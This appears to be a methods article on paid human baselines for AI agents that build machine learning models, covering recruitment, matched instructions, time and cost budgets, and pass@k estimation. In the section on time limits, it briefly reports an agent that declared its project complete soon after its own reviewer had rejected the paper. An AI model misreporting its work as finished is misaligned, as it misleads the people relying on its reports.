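# Paid crowd workers as the human baseline for AI that builds machine learning models: methods and limits

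## What a paid-worker baseline for building machine learning models is

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a task, used as a reference for an AI system's score. In a paid-worker baseline, the people come from outside the research team and do the task for money. Here the task is to build a machine learning model. The worker receives data and a goal, and returns a program that makes good predictions or, if it is a language model, gives better answers than before. AI agents now do much of this work. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a terminal in which it can run code, until it submits a result. An agent's score means little without knowing how well people do on the same problem, which researchers can find out by hiring people to attempt it.

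### The steps, and which of them software has taken over

Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will cancel next month. The first step is data preparation, which means collecting the records, correcting errors, joining the tables and deciding how to handle missing data. The next step is feature engineering, which means converting the raw records into inputs a model can learn from more easily, such as "days since the last complaint" instead of a list of dates. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past examples. Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't change, such as the size of the model.

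A builder usually ends up with many versions and chooses between them by scoring each on validation data, which are examples not used in training. The winner's validation score overstates how good it is, because the builder picked it for doing well on those examples and some of that was luck. A reliable final score requires a held-out test on fresh examples that played no part in training or in any choice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked their final training method by its score on one benchmark, which made that benchmark validation data. For the test, they used a separate behavioural audit that they had not used to select anything. This precaution matters more with agents, because an agent may produce a hundred versions where a person produces two, and the best result out of k independent attempts (best-of-k)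 tends to rise with k even when the attempts are all equally good.

Software automated parts of this sequence before language models could write usable code. These older methods, collectively called AutoML, search over algorithms and settings for a given dataset. A person still has to define the problem and usually clean the data. Language-model agents can handle more of the steps. A guide from the chip maker NVIDIA uses them for feature engineering. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents choose which 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train on, while the training recipe stays fixed. Fortune (2026) described an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent adjusted the training code and starting settings of a much smaller model.

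Agents also attempt post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent in *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) averaged 23.2% on the benchmark's tests, compared with 51.1% for official versions post-trained by teams of specialists. By October, the agents in *Athanor* (2026) were running post-training end to end on public data, at a cost of about $12,000 in GPU time and inference. The term "automated model development" covers everything from AutoML to agents like these.

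### Labelling, judging and building

Researchers recruit crowd workers through an online platform and pay them for a defined task without employing them. Crowd workers have contributed to machine learning for two decades, mostly by labelling the data that models train on, such as marking what a picture shows or whether a comment is abusive. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the best-known such platform, advertised itself for "simple and repetitive tasks". In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, lists surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation among the work, and describes the pay as typically low.

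Crowd workers also judge what finished models produce. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five ratings per response. The workers agreed only loosely with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average worker's agreement with the mean of the others was 0.320, while the language model o3's agreement with the workers' mean was 0.583. Where o3 and the workers differed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suspected that the workers knew too little about the subject or had spent too little time.

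A paid-worker baseline for model building requires crowd workers to build the models, and few studies have had them do this. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), 100 Mechanical Turk workers each taught an image classifier to tell objects apart by photographing a few examples. The workers chose the training data and software did the rest, and the study did not compare them with an AI agent. FeatureHub, in which freelance data scientists wrote features for shared prediction problems, came closer to actual model building.

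### Where the paid people come from

On microtask platforms such as Prolific, many largely anonymous people do short tasks for a fixed price. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 (£6) an hour and recommends at least $12 (£9). It cites evidence that studies attract a narrower range of participants when they pay less than about $12.50 an hour for up to 15 minutes, or about $16 an hour for half-hour studies. The evidence also suggests that most participants expect a higher hourly rate for longer studies, but Prolific gives no comparable figure for an afternoon of programming. Screening on such platforms tends to be light. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, asked for people aged 23 or older with work experience and included dummy questions to catch anyone who was not reading.

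Kauffman reports that Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date it closes permanently. Anyone who wants to repeat an older Mechanical Turk study now has to recruit from a different population.

On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, clients hire individuals with profiles and ratings for longer skilled work. Two studies that both use freelancers can differ greatly in whom they hire, because each research team sets its own selection criteria. For *Tendem* (2026), a comparison of ways to get office work done, the team preferred the cheapest bidder with a job success rate above 80%, or a promising newcomer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, required a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, plus two years of Python. It paid $200 for each finished task with a five-hour limit, which works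 out to at least $40 an hour, and used Upwork's screenshot feature to check that people were not consulting AI.

*SUPER* (2024) used the screening most relevant to machine learning. Its researchers looked on Upwork for people who had run machine learning experiments, gave applicants a pilot task the researchers had already solved, and compared the results. The freelancers they kept then solved 45 tasks, each of which required getting somebody else's research code to run. Their solutions served as the answer key for grading agents, so the study yields no human score. But it shows that a marketplace can supply people able to do part of the job of building machine learning models.

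Contractors are skilled outsiders whom an evaluator hires directly, usually after screening, and pays by the hour or by result. The distinction between contractors and marketplace workers is less clear when a recruitment company supplies them. *APEX-Agents* (2026) recruited 256 professionals, with an average of 12.9 years of experience, through Mercor's talent marketplace. *StoreBench* (2026) used contract experts to run simulated online shops in shifts with a median span of 5.1 hours, including breaks. These experts reported their own qualifications, which nobody verified. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began.

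### What a baseline can be for

The right people to hire depend on the question, which is often how well a given group performs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people worked on each task of building an AI agent for a business, and the researchers matched their conditions to the AI system's as closely as they could. Fully matched conditions would mean the same instructions, data, tools, computing power, feedback and scoring. The time budget was a soft limit of four hours, counted as working time rather than calendar time until delivery. The AI system trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. But this was an AI-assisted baseline, because the people could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant. The AI system ran on the same model, so the comparison is closer to people using the model against the model by itself than to people against AI. The people also built agents around existing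 language models, which is related to training a model but requires different skills.

Other studies use the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software, machine learning and security with about five years' experience. AI success rates fell steadily as the human time rose. Timing real attempts is expensive, and the researchers used their own estimates for 21 of the 169 tasks. Such estimates can be quite inaccurate. On a sample of 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents*, experts predicted an average of 1.70 hours, but the work took an average of 1.37.

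A client or an economist may care more about whether AI could replace paid workers at the price they charge. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, wrote programming and data analysis tasks modelled on freelance job postings, with a median fixed price of about $250. They credited a model with a job's price whenever its work passed automated tests, and added up the "earnings". No freelancer did the tasks, so the posted price stands in for one. Passing a test on a synthetic task is probably easier than satisfying a client, so the totals likely overstate what the models could have earned. *Tendem*'s preference for the cheapest acceptable bidder suits this question, but it would be a poor way to find out what skilled people can do.

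### Better than which humans

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that their agents "outperform human researchers". The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, scored from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels). Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for roughly $18,000. The humans, two of the paper's authors, spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the agents were free to invent new methods, and the result doesn't show how a larger group of specialists with the same freedom would have done.

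The same score can also support opposite conclusions, depending on which group of people it is compared with. In the data science competition described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), the language model GPT-4o ranked 14th among 29 teams, about as well as the typical entrant and much worse than the best. A current model would presumably place higher than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but any rank in the middle of the field would leave the same ambiguity. An agent that outperformed the 100 Mechanical Turk workers who taught image classifiers could also be said to have beaten humans, but that bar is much lower. Only one of those workers reported extensive knowledge of machine learning, and 51 had either never heard of it or did not know what it does.

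Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust claims about whether humans or AI perform better, including the frequent claim of "super-human" performance.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to give anonymous crowd workers and an autonomous agent the same prompt and have both build a whole model. *AppSci-Bench* points out that human baselines of any kind are scarce for agents. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. In *GAIN*, crowd workers received the same instructions as the language models, apart from the answer format, but their task was to choose one of three actions. PPC Land reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford studied 48 workers and four agent systems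 on 16 office and technical tasks.

The closest match in machine learning is the study by Chen and colleagues. The goal was to train a small language model to stop one bad behavior, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) or complying with disguised harmful requests, without damaging its general abilities. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on one GPU, see the score and try again.

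The baseline came from 28 researchers in the vetted pool of Surge AI, a company that supplies workers for AI projects. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the habits studied. They earned $150 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour in inference costs for an agent. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in a web form. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, but the concept had to be their own. The research team then implemented the 30 resulting ideas, which covered seven of the ten habits, and ran the training for each with three random seeds.

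On every benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one of them gets zero overall, however well it does on the rest. A method that significantly harms general abilities fails outright.

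The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven habits, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. But on three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. This is unsurprising, because the people could not run anything, and a single trial run might have exposed the fault. The agents, meanwhile, had about 150 scored methods per habit to choose the best from. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

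A second experiment in the same study is fairer on this point, because agents did the iterating on both sides. Thirty runs started from a human idea and thirty from an agent's idea, and the two groups got about the same results. The experts' ideas therefore gave the agents no measurable advantage, at least on problems with existing benchmarks and a literature the agents had already read. It is still unknown what the same 28 people could build with a GPU and a working day. They count as crowd workers only in the broad sense that a platform recruited them for a defined task, and their results can't be used to predict what people on a microtask site would do.

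*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gave a person a larger role, and the result was less one-sided. An agent searched for training data, and a human then chose which of it to use, under the same budget, training process and evaluation as the agents working alone. For one small model, the human's selection raised the mathematics score from 65.3 to 72.5, while the strongest agent's selection lowered it to 61.0. The agent did better in science, medicine and code, and the two were about level on average across all five subjects. Because the human chose only from data an agent had found, the comparison measures judgement about data and leaves out most of the other steps of building a model.

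## Giving people and AI agents the same instructions, tools and information

The experts Chen and colleagues hired couldn't test their ideas, while the agents could. Many comparisons of people with AI contain similar differences, some harder to spot, such as a worked example that only one side received.

### Reliability, validity and ability

In measurement theory, a score should be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives about the same result, and valid, meaning that it reflects what the researchers claim to be measuring. A baseline from three freelancers is probably unreliable, because another three could have scored quite differently. A baseline can also be reliable without being valid. If every worker spends the first hour installing software, their scores may agree closely but still be a poor measure of how well they build models.

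The answer key can also be at fault. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 Prolific participants questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony and social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since participants answered with sliders and the benchmarks use multiple choice. Either way, a low human score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that people are bad at the task.

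In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions alone can change human scores. The task was to answer questions about pictures, using 960 items from ten benchmarks. The main group of 100 Prolific participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. Average accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the picture briefly and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they had unlimited viewing time and also read the question beforehand. On one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of 20 AI models that answered the same items, 13 scored higher than people tested in the first condition, but only 6 scored higher than people tested in the second. People also agreed with each other much more in the second condition, so the set-up affected the reliability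 of their answers as well as their average accuracy.

Nobody would limit a freelancer to an 80-millisecond glimpse. But seeing the question first added 5.2 points even among people who could look as long as they liked. Researchers could easily fail to report whether people saw the question first.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does in a test, from competence, which is their underlying knowledge or ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied this distinction to AI. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do know something about gravity and that their clumsiness hid it. The same reasoning can also support a real difference in competence. A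 chimpanzee raised among people doesn't start speaking English, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a real difference in ability the more likely explanation.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by passing its images through a model of the retina. They can give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of permitted answers. Or they can adapt the task to each side, even if the materials then differ, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

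Firestone was mainly interested in whether machines process information as people do. Ying and colleagues call this being "human-like", as opposed to "human-level", which means scoring as high as people. Studies of model building are nearly always about whether agents are human-level, and a company that needs a classifier has little reason to care whether an agent makes the same mistakes as people. But the gap between an agent's performance and its ability still matters to that company. If an agent failed because its terminal cut off long error messages, someone could fix that quickly, and the old score would then be a poor guide to how well the agent performs.

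### What a published baseline should include

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines using standards from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They looked at how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people, and wrote recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline, condensed into a checklist. The plain-language summary of *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* gives two examples of what goes wrong. Many studies include too few people, and in others the people and the AI do different tasks. The second fault is easy to miss because the task usually has the same name for both.

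Several of their recommendations reappear in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. It cites the review when advising researchers to calculate in advance how many participants they need, watch for bias in recruitment, and report how uncertain the human score is. It also repeats the review's warnings that a test written for models may need a different interface before people can use it, and that shortening the test for people makes the results harder to compare. STREAM covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement.

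To meet the minimum standard for a human baseline, a developer must report how many people took part, their qualifications, summary statistics for their results, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, the developer must also report how it recruited and motivated the people, how uncertain their score is, and how long they spent on a typical question. It must disclose any important difference between the people's test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the AI's score.

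The developer must also describe the AI's prompts, tools and scaffolding (the program that passes instructions to the model, runs its commands and manages its memory). Readers can then compare the two descriptions to check whether one side got more help. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people, like models, can score below their ability if researchers don't give them enough time, tools or motivation. The human baseline is then too low, and the AI looks more capable than it is.

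Few reports come close to this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that the studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models with STREAM and found that the developers included many of the details inconsistently and that a few details were missing from all three. STREAM also covers only reporting, so a developer could get full credit for an unfair comparison that was perfectly documented.

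### How a few examples changed a result

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about grammar in which people and language models had been given different guidance. In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer near the barns owns bark", the verb "bark" has to agree with "dogs", which is a clause away. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been tested "zero-shot", with no explanation of the task. When he added a few examples to the prompt as a rough equivalent of the people's training, the models did as well as people or better.

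The models also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had attempted, although there are no human scores on those sentences for comparison. No one can say exactly how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to one session of human training. Still, the original conclusion that people were better at this kind of grammar depended on guidance that only people had received.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quicker to excuse failures in people than in models. Researchers may blame nerves when a student does badly in an exam, but conclude that a model that does badly lacks the ability. In studies that compare freelancers with agents, the bias could easily favor the agents instead. A developer may rewrite an agent's prompt twenty times, while the freelancers work from the first draft of a job description.

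Feedback can also change what people think the task is. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) reports a small pilot in which students answered 32 yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences. The correct answer always depended on whether the second sentence followed from the first, but some students got instructions for a different task. One student, who was told to judge whether the second sentence was a paraphrase, saw after each question whether the answer was correct and soon worked out the real task. Another student with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. When the instruction was about grammar, one student with feedback worked out the real task and another became confused.

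The pilot had too few students to be more than an illustration. But in model building, a score after each submission can have the same effect. It shows the builder what the researchers meant by an unclear instruction, so a side that gets scores also gets clearer instructions.

### The same words or the same information

The simplest rule is to give people and AI agents exactly the same text, which anyone can check. Researchers who write separate "equivalent" versions may help the side they favour, perhaps without noticing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes something close to this rule for general tests of ability, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools for people and AI. Even small edits can matter. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reused the instructions from an earlier experiment with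 people almost word for word. But the people's version ended with a request to answer as quickly as possible, and the models' version replaced this with a list of the answer options, so only the people had a reason to hurry.

Identical wording is essential when a study compares how people and models interpret instructions. In their main experiment, Webson and colleagues gave each Mechanical Turk worker a single test item, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier items, and gave the models the same items. When an instruction was misleading, the workers did what it asked. Most of the models tended to answer a different, more usual question about the item's two sentences, though GPT-4 behaved more like the people. The researchers would probably have missed this difference if they had rewritten the prompt to suit either the workers or the models.

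However, a person and a program can get different information from the same text or file. Kang and colleagues tested people on several benchmarks, including V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures. Their participants never averaged more than 60.6% on V\*, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two figures come from somewhat different versions of the test, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen of fixed size. On one V\* item, 13 of the 14 models that read the picture and question together answered correctly, compared with at most two out of five people. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

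In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) tested how well 134 Mechanical Turk workers and an image-recognition program could recognise a new type of object after one example. They gave the workers blurred reminders, which the program didn't need because it could store a perfect copy of every picture. They also used only nonsense shapes, because people have years of experience with real objects. On the harder trials, the program did better than people on types it had seen five times (79.6% compared with 71.9%). On types it had seen once, it scored 36.7% and people scored 70.4%. The adjustments therefore didn't favour people in every case. But an aid that offsets one difference can create another, and Cowley and colleagues concede that some workers may have just compared the test picture with the reminder.

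Researchers can also take tools away from people. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of puzzles for language models without tools, people could use only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They could not use web search, calculators, code, copy-paste or AI. This is reasonable for puzzles that took people about a minute. But programmers normally look things up and copy code, so a programming baseline under those rules would not reflect how they work and would depend heavily on memory.

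The human score of 90.8% in *Humanity's First Exam* is also inflated, because the researchers kept only puzzles that at least three of four people had solved, which guaranteed a score of at least 75%. On the original 315 puzzles, people scored 80.3%.

For tasks that take hours, giving people and AI agents the same information is probably a better rule than giving them identically worded instructions. Both receive every fact about the task, but the help they get with using the interface can differ. The weakness of this rule is that researchers have to judge what counts as a fact about the task, so they should publish both sets of instructions in full.

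### Why a single decision is easier to match

*GAIN* shows that a study can give crowd workers almost the same instructions as AI models. The workers read the models' prompt but answered by pressing a button, whereas the models produced structured text. Each scenario describes a company's goal and a rule that gets in the way of it. Most scenarios also include pressure to break the rule, such as an angry client or a bonus. For each of the 1,200 scenarios, seven workers chose whether to follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior, for a total of 8,400 decisions.

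The difference was clearest when breaking the rule would benefit the employee personally. People then broke it 20.1% of the time, up from 10.9% with no pressure, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. The buttons alone can't explain a gap this large. But the prompt also asked the models to explain their decision, while the workers apparently only had to choose. Having to justify a choice in writing may make someone less willing to break a rule for personal gain. The researchers had also used 240 of the scenarios mainly to develop the prompt and try out the models.

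The people also disagreed with one another, even though they all read the same wording. Their agreement was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had excluded workers who failed the attention checks, and they take the low agreement as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas. Some of the disagreement could still come from workers understanding the same prompt differently.

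In *GAIN*, the prompt contains everything that either side learns about a scenario. In a four-hour coding task, however, builders get most of their information after the prompt, from error messages, documentation, training results and the score of their first attempt. Two builders who start from the same text can know very different things after twenty minutes if one has a familiar editor and a live training chart and the other sees only the last few lines of output. Researchers therefore also have to match the environment that produces this later information, which is more work than matching the text.

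### An instruction packet for a four-hour task

Suppose researchers want to compare how well freelancers and an agent can raise a classifier's score in four hours with one GPU and five scored submissions.

Researchers can start by making two lists. The first contains everything a freelancer would learn from the job post, the onboarding call, any examples and the replies to questions. The second contains everything the agent would receive, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task), the task itself, the descriptions of its tools, and any messages the scaffolding adds during the task, such as a warning that 30 minutes remain. The researchers then add to each list any facts about the task that appear only on the other. Instructions for using the interface can still differ, since a freelancer needs to know where the upload button is and an agent needs the upload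 command.

Next, both the people and the agent should get a trial run. Cowley and colleagues recommend pilots to check whether people understand the task, and adjusting a prompt after a few test runs serves the same purpose for an agent. Both sides should get a similar amount of piloting, and the pilot results should be left out of the comparison. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team as participants, because team members have their own ideas about how to do the task. The two human researchers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* co-wrote the paper, so they knew things that no packet contains.

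After the pilot, the researchers freeze the packet. These are the items that need to match:

| Item | What both sides get | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The same training and validation files, with the same notes on known errors | Extra labelled examples help one side train a better model and choose more accurately between versions |
| Internet | The same rule on what they may look up or download | The side with access can download a stronger model or find a published solution |
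| Libraries | The same software, installed and tested in advance | A freelancer who spends 40 minutes on installation has 3 hours 20 minutes left |
| Feedback | A score on the same examples, equally precise and equally fast | The side with better feedback wastes less time on ideas that don't work |
| Submissions | Five each, with the same rule on which one counts | The side with more attempts has more chances to get lucky |
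| Clarifying questions | The same right to ask, with written answers that go to everyone | The side that can ask avoids spending hours on the wrong goal |

The four-hour limit must also be defined the same way for people and AI agents, and the packet must state whether people may use AI assistants.

Equal rules on internet access can still favour one side. A complete ban probably helps the agent, because its model was trained on a great deal of public documentation and code, while most freelancers look such things up as they work. With open access, either side might find somebody else's solution for the same dataset. Giving both a saved copy of the libraries' documentation would avoid most of these problems.

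The five interim scores each side gets should come from validation data, and the final result should come from a held-out test set that neither side sees.

Clarifying questions are the hardest to match, because people and models may not be equally good at noticing that something is unclear. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), language models and researchers with machine learning experience looked for gaps that would prevent someone from carrying out a research plan. Both got the same inputs and instructions, and the people located the gaps substantially better. They were also good at resolving the gaps once they had found them. This task is closer to model building than picture questions are, although nobody had to build anything.

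If the same holds for a coding task, being allowed to ask questions helps freelancers more than agents. Suppose the packet gives the goal as "accuracy" and doesn't mention that rare classes count as much as common ones. A freelancer may well ask about this, while an agent may be more likely to assume the usual definition. A ban on questions would remove an advantage that people have in real jobs. If the researchers want to know who would do better on a real, partly unclear job, they should let both sides ask questions and have someone ready to answer the agent too. If they only want to compare skill at building models, they should use the pilot to find and fix gaps in the packet, so that little is left to ask.

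Some differences will remain, but researchers can estimate how much they matter. The cheaper way is to run the agent once with its own packet and once with the freelancers'. If its score hardly changes, the wording probably doesn't explain the gap between the agent and the people. If its score changes by as much as the gap, the comparison can't show which is better. Testing different packets on people costs more, because researchers would need a new group of freelancers for each version. Anyone who had already worked on the same classifier would remember what helped the first time.

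## Comparing time, cost and repeated attempts

A limit of "four hours each" for freelancers and agents is ambiguous unless it specifies working time, GPU time or calendar time. A freelancer might start a training run at seven in the evening and look at the result at nine the next morning, which could mean ten minutes of work, eight hours on the GPU and fourteen hours of calendar time. An agent could see the result as soon as the run finished and start another.

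### Which hours, and whose money

Active hours are the time a person spends working on the task, which hourly pay normally covers. Calendar time runs from the start of the job to delivery, including sleep and work for other clients. Computing time is how long the GPU is in use. All three can be combined into a single cost in money, which depends on wages and prices that month. An agent has no clear equivalent of active hours, because its working speed depends on how fast the provider's servers generate text. The same model on faster servers gets more done in four hours without being any better at machine learning.

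*TML-Bench* (2026), a set of prediction problems on tabular data, gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train models, improve them and write a submission file. Scoring happens afterwards and doesn't count toward the time limit. If an agent overruns by more than a short grace period, the run counts as a timeout even if a finished file exists. The people in *AppSci-Bench* instead had a soft limit, which lets someone finish a nearly complete model that would get no credit under a hard limit.

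*TasteVal* ended each attempt, whether by an expert or a model, after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of calendar time, whichever came first. GPU time counted only while the GPU was busy, so an expert could think about a result overnight, and a model could generate as much text as it liked, without using it up. The experts needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, so the money spent on one expert attempt would have bought about 32 model runs.

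The same number of GPU hours can also allow different work. In *TasteVal*, each builder had one GPU and ran one experiment at a time. Doubling the hours would have allowed more rounds of learning from results, while doubling the GPUs would only have allowed more experiments per round.

Agents also tend to stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects with limits on tokens, computing and time, which they could check at any time. Both finished after spending less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), which sets seven machine learning tasks on a single graphics card, GPT-5.5 used on average only 38% of the time allowed for a forecasting task. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard,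 GPT-5.5 was prompted to continue each time it stopped before time was up. Freelancers paid by the hour have a reason to use all four hours, while those paid a fixed price have a reason to stop as soon as the result looks acceptable. Researchers therefore need to report the time each side used as well as the time allowed, and decide beforehand whether anyone will tell either side to keep going.

The length of the time limit can change the result. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks for another model, and part of the job is getting the difficulty right. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, and the group of tasks it did best on also changed. The extra time mainly helped with difficulty, because an agent has to run the other model on a draft to find out how hard it is, then adjust the draft. Model building has the same bottleneck. If one training run takes 40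 minutes, nobody can learn from more than six runs in four hours, regardless of skill.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that returns diminish faster for agents than for people, and that an agent can usually either do a task for less than a person would charge or not do it at all. If this is right, short time limits favour agents and long ones favour people, so a study with a single limit could find either side ahead depending on the limit. The claim is a broad generalisation, and Kimi K3's score is some evidence against it, since it nearly tripled with four times the time. Still, the argument is a good reason to record each builder's best model so far at several points, such as every half hour, and publish the whole curve for both sides.

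### A budget in several currencies

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limited time and money separately. Each agent had to build a cheap test whose scores for 13 AI models would agree with those from 14 established benchmarks. It had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and tool use, and a separate $100 for trying out draft questions on models, so thinking at length couldn't use up the money it needed for trials. Once the agent had frozen its test, the researchers ran it under a further limit of $120 in total and $30 per model.

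Fable 5's finished test hit the running limit after producing 20 of the 39 intended scores, so the researchers left it out of the main ranking. Tests of almost the same length also had very different running costs. Grok 4.7's 107 questions cost $8.63 to run on all the models, and Opus 5's 108 questions cost $105.24. Grok's test also ordered the models most accurately, getting about 75% of pairs right. Running costs could differ in the same way for classifiers. A freelancer and an agent might spend the same amount building one, but the client might find that one of the two costs ten times as much to use.

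No person attempted the task under these limits. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the agent-built tests with a random sample of 120 existing questions. They chose sixteen public sources, decided how many questions to take from each and prepared the grading, and a program then drew the questions. Of the eight agent-built tests that ran to completion, seven reproduced the benchmarks' scores better than the sample did, but only four ordered the models better. The comparison shows that three hours of an agent's research can produce a test no better than a random draw from sensibly chosen sources, but it doesn't show how a skilled person would have done with three hours and $200.

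Each agent also made only one attempt. The 95% ranges that Zhang and colleagues give for the difference from the random sample account for chance in which models the tests covered, but not for how much an agent's work would vary between attempts. A second round could therefore rank the agents differently.

### The best of several attempts

Agent runs are cheap enough to repeat, so many studies report the best of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

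Researchers don't know p and have to estimate it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced what is now the usual method. Run the agent n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 20 runs, for example, there are 125,970 possible groups of eight, and 24,310 of them contain no success. The estimate for the best of eight is therefore 81%.

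Putting the observed success rate, 15%, straight into the simpler formula gives 73%, but the 2021 paper shows that this method gives too low a figure on average. The observed rate can be too high or too low, and low errors reduce the best-of-k figure by more than high errors raise it. The bias shrinks with more runs, and with 30 successes in 200 runs the two methods differ by less than one percentage point.

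*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator requires the n attempts to be independent draws and n to be reasonably large relative to k. If 3 of 20 runs succeed, the estimator gives a 100% success rate for the best of 20, because the only possible group of 20 contains all three successes. That figure is unreliable because n is no larger than k. Independence fails if an agent can read notes from its earlier runs, or if freelancers see each other's solutions. It also fails when someone counts the test cases passed by a single submission as separate attempts, which is the main mistake *Beyond Pass@k* discusses.

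The estimator also counts a success whether or not anyone could have recognised it. In practice, somebody has to choose which of the k models to submit without seeing the test answers. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how far the chosen model falls short of the best one. Their agents worked on data science competitions for 24 hours per task, and each result was a percentile against past human entries. When an agent made a series of fresh attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, that submission was 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best hidden test score. When the agent worked in one continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues think the gap was smaller because the agent kept using the same validation method throughout the session, which made its scores easier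 to compare.

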